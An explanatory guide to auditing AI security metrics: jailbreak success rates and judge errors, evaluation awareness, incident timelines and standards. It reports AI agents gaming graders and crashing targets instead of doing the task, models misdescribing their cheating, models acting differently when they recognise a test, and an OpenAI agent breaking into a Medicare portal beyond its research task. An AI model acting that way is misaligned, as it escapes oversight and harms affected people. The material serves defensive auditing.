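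In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. These figures are consistent with the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 60% |

The systems are equally safe, but one appears 14 points worse because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's responses. Knowing that the judge is "80% accurate" would not reveal this.

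Such differences occur in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a judge based on ChatGPT, with rates of 64% and 36%.

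*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides more systematic evidence from attacks on four open models. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Judges would probably do better in an ordinary test, because this sample left out every response the first judge had passed, including the obvious refusals. Having several judges vote may not help, because for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

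Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of its responses. If the errors are independent, then after 50 responses per request the judge will have flagged at least one response for 69% of the requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that generated the most responses looked the most successful, but was the least successful after correcting for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

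The bank can partly avoid the problem by checking whether a payment appeared in the test database, which doesn't require a language model to grade the result. The hospital group's task is harder because a reply can reveal a diagnosis without using any words from the patient's record.

### Working back to the true rate

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

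a = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Timm and colleagues measured these errors for the judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard by having their own experts label 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so its TPR was 76.4%. For an observed success rate of 40%, the estimate is

(0.40 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 51%

At low rates, the correction can instead lower the estimate. A model that never gave harmful help would still have an expected measured success rate of 2.3%, so an observed 2% could consist entirely of false positives.

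A single correction can also be wrong for a particular topic. The labelled sample contained no false positives for biology or cyberattacks, but the judge missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology and 11% in cyber. An observed success rate of 40% would therefore mean a true rate of about 60% in biology and 45% in cyber.

The error rates are also estimates. The 95% interval for the share of missed successes runs from 18.7% to 29.3%. With this uncertainty alone, the corrected rate of 51% could be anywhere from 48% to 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the observed rate.

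Correcting the observed success rate does not make it reliable if the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the observed rate. This difference is 0.74 for FAR.AI's judge, so an error of one percentage point becomes about 1.3 points. If the difference were 0.1, the same error would become ten percentage points.

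Fiedler also shows the danger of measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying them to another. In an experiment with biology exam questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Auditors therefore need human labels for each system they compare.

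FAR.AI's labels do not meet this requirement for the most robust models. The final sample contained no successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the 23.6% comes entirely from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The experts at first labelled five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks where the judge had not, but a second, blind review reclassified all five as harmless, which shows that human labels contain errors too. The second review covered only cases where the labeller and the judge disagreed, so it could increase their agreement but not reduce it.

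### Intervals, dependence and zero successes

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only a sample of possible attacks. In the first illustrative test of the bank's assistant, 15 of 500 emails worked, or 3%. If the emails were independent, the 95% confidence interval by the Wilson method would be 1.8% to 4.9%. The testers reached 12 of their 50 goals, or 24%. The interval for that rate is much wider, at 14% to 37%, because there were only 50 goals.

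The emails are unlikely to be independent, since ten of them pursued each goal. If the assistant has a weakness for one kind of payment, all ten emails about that payment may work. A standard adjustment divides the number of attempts by

1 + (attempts per goal − 1) × correlation

where the correlation is 0 if the attempts at a goal are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. With ten attempts per goal and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 500 emails provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval around 3% then widens to roughly 1% to 9%. More emails for the same 50 goals would narrow it only slightly, and the bank would do better to add goals.

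The simplest textbook interval, which assumes that results follow a bell curve, is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the paper's simulations of small tests whose questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

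The textbook confidence interval fails when no attack succeeds, because it runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three gives a better upper limit, which is 3 divided by the number of independent attempts. For 300 attempts the limit is 1%, because a system with a true attack success rate of 1% would still resist all 300 about 5% of the time.

At that rate, an attacker who sends the 500 emails allowed in the bank's scope statement would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 29,000 independent failures in a row, if every email has the same chance of success. Seeing no successes in 300 emails is therefore weak evidence that the system can resist a persistent attacker.

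The limit is higher still if the attempts repeat each other or the judge misses successes. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 different emails sent ten times each, and the assistant always handles the same email the same way. The test then contains only 30 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 10%. If all 300 attempts are independent but the judge misses 23.6% of successes, the limit is about 1.3%.

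### Systems tuned to a public test

Auditors can look for signs that a developer has trained on a public test by comparing a system's scores on public and unpublished attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on the new ones, and every other model also did much worse. Tuning to public tests would produce this pattern, but the new prompts may also have been harder. Testers would need new prompts as hard as the public ones to separate the two explanations.

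When a developer publishes its training data, auditors can check it directly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) searched the published training sources of a prompt injection detector for phrases from the benchmarks used to test such detectors. Developers had published enough for an audit of only two of the detectors studied, so the study had to rely on developers' descriptions for the others.

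The same study compared detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 57.9% of injections on one test set and 10.4% on another. Its predecessor caught 2.9% and 36.0%, so the detectors' order reversed between the two sets. A bank that chose a detector from one public score could easily choose the wrong one. The bank should also test candidates on unpublished hostile emails written by its own testers.

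### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It showed the models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked a few questions about each, such as whether someone needed the answer for a real task. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

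Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. It also assumes that the models answered honestly. The choice of real-use records could affect the result too, because all the models tended to regard records of Claude's work as more like real use than records of GPT's or Gemini's. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

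Searching a model's replies for remarks about being tested is a poor way to tell whether it recognizes a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, since an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and a refusal. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which manipulating a model's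 internal signals of test awareness changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing written remarks about a test had little effect on the answers.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once tests show that a model's behaviour depends on the setting, safety claims should be narrowed accordingly, whatever the cause. If the bank's assistant recognises a test, this could raise or lower the measured success rate. The assistant might ignore hidden instructions because it treats the email as a test, or follow them because no real money is involved. The auditors should therefore give their invented customers ordinary names and plausible histories. They could also ask the model to tell test emails from genuine ones, without letting the genuine ones leave the bank, and report how well it does.

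### Agents that cheat on the test

Testers increasingly use AI agents as attackers, and an agent may succeed by exploiting the test instead of the target. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes what CAISI found when it searched its old test logs. It distinguishes "solution contamination", in which an agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In an internal benchmark where agents must exploit known software flaws, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs. They crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of using the flaw. In two public benchmarks, CAISI detected successful cheating in 0.3% of the logs or less.

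The bank's test could fail in the same way. If the attacking agent can write to the test database, it may insert a payment directly. An automatic judge that checks only for new payments would then record a successful prompt injection, even though the assistant never read a hostile email.

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some of the institute's cyber tests. When questioned, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find suspicious logs and reviews logs by hand before it publishes capability results.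 It treats the monitor's counts as lower limits because the monitor can miss cases.

### A checklist for a reported rate

An auditor who receives a success rate from a supplier or a test team can work through these steps:

1. Get the numbers of successes, attempts and goals, and the rule for combining attempts. Recalculate the rate per attempt and per goal.
2. Write down the success criterion, the goals and the attacker's conditions. Before comparing two rates, check that these match and that both attackers had the same number of attempts.
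3. Read a sample of the goals and confirm that achieving each one would break a stated rule.
4. Ask how often plain requests succeed when testers repeat them as many times as the attack.
5. Have people label a random sample of the responses the judge flagged and of those it passed, separately for each system and type of attack. Use each group's share of all responses when estimating the judge's error rates.
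6. If successes are rare, read every one. If there are none, give the judge some responses known to be harmful and check that it flags them.
7. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for related attempts. For zero successes, divide 3 by the number of independent attempts, then work out what that rate would mean for an attacker with the full budget in the scope.
8. Ask whether the developer could have trained on the test attacks, and run some unpublished ones.
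9. Check how easily the model can tell the test from ordinary use, and report the result beside the success rate.
10. If an AI agent carried out the attacks, read the logs of its successes and confirm that each one went through the system under test.

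## Measuring detection, containment and recovery

Once an attack succeeds, auditors can measure how quickly the organisation notices it, stops it and repairs the effects. Two organisations' times are comparable only if both use the same starting and stopping points.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | First unauthorised action | A person or an automatic control recognises the attack |
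| Containment time | Recognition | The attacker can do no further harm |
| Restoration time | Normal service stops | Service returns to a level agreed in advance |
| Time to fix | Recognition | The original attack and new variations on it fail in a retest |
| Notification time | Recognition | The people affected have read the notice or had a fair chance to |

Time to detection should include the time an alert goes unread. Time to restore service and time to fix the weakness need separate measurements because an organisation can often resume service with fewer permissions before it has removed the weakness.

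### The Australian Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agency's security team first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

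OpenAI's notification time was at least 29 days measured from when its security team documented the breach, and 83 days measured from the breach itself. Auditors should ask for both figures, because the shorter one leaves out the weeks when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate and recommended considering mandatory reporting with a deadline. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

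The review also criticised the government's incident procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but not for an AI agent that broke in while doing research. As a result, officials were slow to consider the wider implications. An auditor can test for similar delays by sending a realistic warning to the bank's public security address on a Friday evening and measuring how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

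### Attacks that nobody notices

Average detection time can favour organisations that miss most attacks, because it counts only the attacks they detect. Suppose testers stage 20 attacks on the bank and 20 on the hospital group. The bank detects 5, after an average of 6 minutes, and the hospital group detects 18, after an average of 40 minutes. The bank has the better average, although it missed 15 attacks and the hospital group missed only 2.

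Better monitoring can even make the average detection time worse. If the bank detects five more attacks as a result, each after three hours, its average rises from 6 minutes to 93.

The share of all staged attacks detected within a fixed time doesn't have this problem. If the hospital group detects 15 of its 20 attacks within a one-hour limit, it scores 75% and the bank scores 25%. The bank has no median detection time over all 20 attacks because it never detected most of them, and the auditor should report this.

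An organisation can't calculate its detection rate from real incidents, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. A useful substitute is the share of known incidents that it found itself, without a tip from a customer, a researcher or the attacker. In the published Medicare timeline, Services Australia's investigation begins with an outside tip, OpenAI's email.

### Stopping the model

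OpenAI's *Control Room* gives an unusually precise containment time. It describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time the job asks a model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI aims to remove it. The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and its public services have separate arrangements.

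The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In the Medicare case, a faster stop would not have helped, because OpenAI discovered the breach only when it looked back through old runs.

An agent that acts every five seconds can take seven more actions during a 35-second delay in containment, and a program it has already started on someone else's server may keep running after the model stops. Auditors should therefore measure containment time up to the last harmful effect rather than the model's last output.

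If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it works again. This is a sensible default for research. At the hospital group, the same design would leave patients' messages unread, so the group would also need a tested way of working without the assistant.

### Rollback, fallback and undoing actions

Rollback time runs from the decision to return to an earlier version until every running copy uses that version and passes a short test. In July 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty code change that had disrupted requests to one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes (OpenAI, 2025). The version before an accidental fault like this is usually safe, but after an attack the organisation first has to find out when the tampering began.

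Suppose the bank trained its assistant on poisoned emails in March and discovers the backdoor in June. The April and May versions may also contain it, so the bank has to restore the February version. An auditor should record the age of the newest version the bank has good reason to trust and the time needed to install it. The rollback also has to cover the assistant's instructions, its saved notes and the databases it consults. Rolling back won't fix a prompt injection weakness if the older version is vulnerable to the same email.

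Fallback coverage measures how much work the organisation can do safely with the AI switched off:

fallback coverage = work completed correctly and on time without the AI ÷ work that arrived

Organisations can use ordinary outages to measure detection, containment and recovery. On 4 March 2026, for example, a scheduling fault at OpenAI caused errors across several models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

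In an illustrative case, the hospital group receives 120 messages an hour and its staff can handle 45 without the assistant, so its fallback coverage is 37.5%. After a four-hour outage, 300 messages are waiting. If the assistant returns and can process 200 an hour, it needs another 3 hours and 45 minutes to clear the backlog while new messages keep arriving. This coverage may be tolerable if staff can pick out the urgent messages first, but it's dangerous if they handle messages in order of arrival. The hospital group should therefore measure coverage of urgent messages separately.

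For an assistant that takes actions, auditors also need the reversible share:

reversible share = unauthorised actions fully undone ÷ all unauthorised actions

A bank can delete a payment that is waiting for approval and may be able to recall one that has just left, but it can't recall an email that a stranger has read. Testers should undo the actions in a test system and report how long that took, because a list of actions that are reversible in theory may include payments the bank can recall for only an hour.

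The percentage gives every action equal weight. If a hijacked assistant misfiles 97 emails and sends three customers' account histories to a criminal, the bank can undo 97% of the assistant's actions, but the other 3% cause nearly all the harm. The auditor should list every kind of action that can't be undone and check whether an employee must approve it first.

### Blocking a newly reported jailbreak

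The time taken to fix a new jailbreak runs from when the report arrives to when the updated system resists the reported jailbreak and new variations on it, without refusing noticeably more genuine requests.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a defence can learn from very few examples. The researchers used six jailbreak methods against three then-current models, each with a filter that screened incoming prompts. For each method, they had another language model write about 1,000 variations on one successful jailbreak, for different harmful requests. They then trained the filter on these variations and on harmless conversations.

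The average success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had not seen, such as requests in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. A defence that searched for text patterns also did well against the original methods, but much worse against the altered ones. An auditor who retests only the reported jailbreak could therefore approve a fix that a small change to the attack would defeat.

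The best filter refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on conversations from the same public collection, which probably helped keep the increase small.

This study uses "rapid" to refer to the number of examples, not to hours. In practice, most of the delay may come from steps other than training. For example, if a report arrives at 10am on Monday, staff read it at 9am on Tuesday, training takes four hours and the new filter goes live at 9am on Wednesday, the response has taken 47 hours. Halving the training time would save only two hours. The method also works only on jailbreaks that the developer has noticed.

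### What the NIST proof shows

In June, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. NIST says the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt, so developers will always have new attacks to find and block. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. Its policy blocks some prompts. A "checker" is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument has six steps:

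1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.
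4. Write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
5. This program can be much shorter than n bits. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If n is 1 million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020.
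6. If the search ever produced a prompt, a program of 10,020 bits would have output it, so the statement that the checker had accepted would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never produces anything. The statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. This doesn't follow from the proof's six steps, though the proof seems to have attracted no published criticism so far. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail's task is to decide whether the prompt is harmful, which doesn't require knowing that length.

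The proof has a gap, because all six steps apply to a policy that blocks every prompt, yet no hostile prompt gets through such a policy. That policy would make the assistant useless, and perhaps no policy can be both useful and completely secure, but the proof does not require the policy to be useful.

Vassilev's second theorem applies the same search to real systems, which limit prompt length. This also limits n, because a program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it. The search program also has to include the policy, whose fixed length Vassilev leaves out of the analysis. A million-token prompt has roughly 4 million characters, while a filter that is itself a language model may have billions of parameters. The search program could then be longer than any prompt the system accepts, and step 6 would no longer produce a contradiction.

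The practical case for continuous monitoring is stronger than the proof. Attackers in the 2026 hijacking competition broke all 13 models, which is reason enough to plan for successful attacks. NIST recommends searching constantly for new hostile prompts, updating regularly to block them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack works. It aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, the theorem doesn't show how many successful prompts exist or how hard they are to find, so it doesn't rule out this aim.

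Auditors can check whether an organisation follows this advice by recording the date of its last search for new attacks, the time between each discovery and the update that blocked it, and the share of old attacks that still fail after the latest update.

### A recovery drill for the bank

NIST's guidance, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, recommends red-team exercises to test whether a system can return to normal after an attack. In the illustrative drill below, testers send a hostile email to a copy of the bank's assistant that contains invented customers. Instructions hidden in the email make the assistant send account details to an outside address, change customers' contact details and save a note telling itself to continue. The copy has the same monitoring as the real system, and the staff on duty don't know about the drill in advance.

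| Time | Event | Evidence the auditor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The assistant takes its first unauthorised action | The hostile email and the assistant's action log |
| 09:10 | The monitoring system raises an alert | The alert, with its original time |
| 09:18 | The duty officer recognises an attack and orders a stop | The incident record and an observer's notes |
| 09:20 | The assistant takes its last action and loses access to accounts | Server logs and a failed attempt to use the old access |
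| 09:30 | Staff start handling emails by hand | The emails and a check of how staff handled them |
| 11:05 | The assistant returns with its approved model, instructions and notes, but staff must approve all outgoing messages | Fingerprints from every running copy and the results of a short test |
| 14:00 | The invented customers' test inboxes receive a notice | The notice, the list of recipients and delivery records |
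| 16:30 the next day | The original email and 50 new variations all fail | The retest results, including the false refusal rate |

Detection took 18 minutes and containment another 2. The bank restored a limited service after 1 hour and 45 minutes. It sent the notices 4 hours and 42 minutes after the duty officer recognised the attack, and the fix took a little over 31 hours.

The assistant took 60 unauthorised actions in those 20 minutes, or three a minute. Staff reversed all 40 changes to contact details, but the other 20 actions were emails they couldn't recall, so the reversible share was 67%. Nobody acted on the alert for eight minutes. At three actions a minute, acting immediately would have prevented 24 of the 60. A faster shutdown could have saved at most two minutes.

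While the assistant was off, 140 emails arrived and staff handled 84 of them correctly and on time, so fallback coverage was 60%.

One drill gives only one value for each measure, and 9am on a working day is probably a favourable time. The bank should repeat the drill at night and with other attacks, including one that is new to its monitoring. The auditor should take the times from logs that the bank's staff can't edit, and check that the servers' clocks agree, because a three-minute difference between them would exceed the containment time in this drill.

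If a hijacked assistant has filed urgent messages as routine, the hospital group should also measure how long it takes until a nurse has seen the last of them. Stopping the assistant does not bring those messages to anyone's attention, so staff have to reread every message it handled after the first unauthorised action.

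## Turning measurements into audit evidence

After these tests, the bank has a success rate, an access list and a set of recovery times. The auditor turns each into audit evidence by comparing it with a requirement and recording enough detail for someone else to check the result.

### From a number to a finding

"The assistant failed 24% of the time" is too vague to support a finding. For the illustrative hijacking test, the auditor would record the following:

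- Criterion: the bank's policy limits how often hostile emails may make the assistant prepare a payment. Staff review every payment afterwards, so the limit is above zero.
- Metric: the share of payment goals that attackers reach at least once in ten emails.
- Threshold: 10% of goals.
- Sample: 50 goals, with ten emails for each.
- Method: the testers count a success when a new payment appears in the test database.
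- Date: 9 to 13 March.
- Version: 4.2, with the instructions, filters and permissions in force on 1 March.
- Uncertainty: a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 37%.
- Who measured: an outside testing company that the bank pays.

This is a finding because even the low end of the interval is above 10%. If the auditor left out the version, the bank could reply that it had already fixed the problem. If the auditor left out how the testers chose the 50 goals, nobody could tell whether they had picked the easiest ones.

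### An audit sheet for the bank

The sheet below lists several measurements in the same form. The figures are illustrative and apply to version 4.2 unless the sheet gives another version.

| Requirement | Result and sample | 95% interval | Who measured, and when | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: attackers reach at most 10% of payment goals in ten emails each | 12 of 50 goals (24%) | 14–37% | Outside testers, 9–13 March | Finding |
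| Test: the filter blocks at most 2% of genuine emails | 18 of 1,000 emails (1.8%) | 1.1–2.8% | Bank staff, 16 March | Undecided |
| Test: the model completes at most 1% of planted canaries | 3 of 1,000 canaries (0.3%) | 0.1–0.9% | Bank's data team, 10 February, version 4.1 | No evidence about version 4.2 |
| Control: at most five accounts can copy the weights | 7 accounts on the access list | None (full count) | Auditor, 10 March | Finding |
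| Control: every running copy matches the approved fingerprint | 20 of 20 copies | None (full count) | Auditor, 10 March | Met on that day |
| Control: staff approve every payment | 6 of 40 payments from the past six months had no approval on record (15%) | 7–29% | Auditor, 11 March | Finding |
| Operating: staff recognise at least 80% of staged attacks within an hour | 5 of 20 attacks (25%) | 11–47% | Outside testers, 9–20 March | Finding |
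| Operating: limited service returns within two hours | 1 hour 45 minutes in one drill | Unknown from one drill | Auditor, 18 March | Met once |

The canary result is well within its limit, but the bank obtained it from an earlier version. The measured false refusal rate is also below its limit, but the true rate could be on either side of 2%. If the true rate is 1.8%, the bank would need to test about 19,000 genuine emails to bring the top of the interval below 2%.

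A full count has no sampling error, but it can still be incomplete. The seven accounts, for example, do not include the administrators and backup staff who can also obtain the weights.

The auditor should also read the rows together, because each finding makes the other more serious. The bank tolerates some hijacked payments because staff review them, yet 15% of the sampled payments had no approval on record. If nobody checked those payments, and hijacked payments miss review at the same rate, roughly 4% of the attack goals (24% × 15%) would end in an unchecked payment.

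### Where the limits come from

One way to set a limit is to work back from the loss an organisation can accept:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerated yearly loss ÷ (hostile emails per year × average loss per success)

If the bank tolerates a loss of $50,000 a year, expects 2,000 hostile emails in that time and would lose an average of $5,000 each time one succeeded, the highest success rate it can accept is 0.5% per email. By the rule of three, testers would need to see 600 independent attacks in a row fail to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit.

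The number of hostile emails is the weakest part of this calculation, because criminals who find an attack that works will send more. The formula also requires a price for the harm. The hospital group can't put a sensible price on a disclosed diagnosis, so it may prefer to treat any disclosure in a test as a finding.

An organisation can instead require each version to do at least as well as the last. This is easy to test, but if the first version was poor, later versions can pass while still being poor. Comparing the system with the best available alternative avoids that problem, although the limit then moves whenever a competitor improves.

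Whichever method it uses, the bank should set the limit and decide how to treat uncertainty before the test. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose a limit of 25% after seeing a result of 24%. The bank can be required to show that the whole interval is below the limit, or the auditor can be required to show that the whole interval is above it. The false refusal result fails under the first rule and passes under the second, because its interval includes the limit. The first rule is stricter and makes sense for unauthorised payments, where a wrong pass does more harm than a repeated test.

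### What the general standards require

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is the most detailed of the general standards on AI security. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Provision | Wording | What it leaves open |
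|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators shall ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" | How many attacks may succeed |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers shall ensure that released systems "have been tested as part of a security assessment process" | What result is good enough |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Developers and operators "should use independent security testers" | What counts as independent |
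| 5.2.1-3.1 | Operators "should ensure that a known good state can be restored" | How quickly |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers should treat major updates "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and test again | What counts as major |

The standard contains no numerical limits. If attacks on a bank's assistant achieved 24% of their goals, the bank could still satisfy provision 5.2.5-1 because it had tested the assistant. The auditor could cite provision 5.1.2-2 against the bank, but would need the bank's own 10% limit to show that the assistant had failed to "withstand" attacks. Another provision lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk.

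ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer. The bank and the hospital group are therefore developers as well as operators, and can't leave the developers' duties to their supplier. ETSI refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against the provisions, but an organisation can conform to the standard without following it.

The US government's equivalents are less settled. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft published for NIST in December 2025. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is guidance on managing risk, so an auditor can use it to organise questions but not to pass or fail a system.

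NIST is also developing overlays, which select and adapt controls from its catalogue SP 800-53 for particular uses of AI. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, after a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so auditors will find both names. Of the five planned overlays, those on adapting a generative assistant and on using a single agent fit the bank best. In January NIST released an annotated outline of a different one, on predictive AI.

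Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Where appropriate, providers must address threats including data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. They must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate.

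The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The bank's email assistant is probably not on the list, but the hospital group's could be if it ranks emergencies. The requirements for most of these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. An auditor should check the date in force before citing Article 15 as binding.

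The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards that support the Act. The standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 began as the draft prEN 18282. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, products that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* explains in its entry on the related quality management standard. A regulator then has to assume that the product complies unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment for use until the standards are approved, and planned to revise it after the Omnibus.

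ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that EN 304 223 can also support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and that ETSI has mapped the standard to the Act and to NIST's profile. An organisation can use such a mapping to submit the same evidence under several frameworks, but the mapping doesn't itself create a presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires internal audits but lets the organisation decide what to measure, how and when. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, whereas NIST's guidance offers no certification. Certification is fairly new; the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO 42001 covers the management system rather than an agent's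 behaviour. The bank could therefore be certified for setting limits, testing against them and acting on failures, even while its assistant was failing the hijacking test.

### When the model changes the next day

Suppose the auditor signs the report on 31 March and the supplier releases version 4.3 on 1 April. The findings on the access list and missing approvals still apply because they concern the bank's staff. The fingerprint check needs a new approved fingerprint. The hijacking and false refusal results apply to a model the bank is about to replace.

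The bank runs its own copy, so it can keep version 4.2 until testers have repeated the tests in those rows. A customer that uses a model over the internet may not have this choice. Waiting is risky if the update fixes a weakness that attackers already know about, so the bank needs a test it can finish in a day or two.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. It also proposes checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, and new releases and serious incidents as they happen, while software would monitor settings and model behaviour continuously.

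ETSI's provision on retesting is a recommendation and covers only major updates. A one-line change to an assistant's instructions may seem minor but could make the assistant much easier to hijack. The bank should therefore rerun its fixed set of attacks after such changes as well as after model updates.

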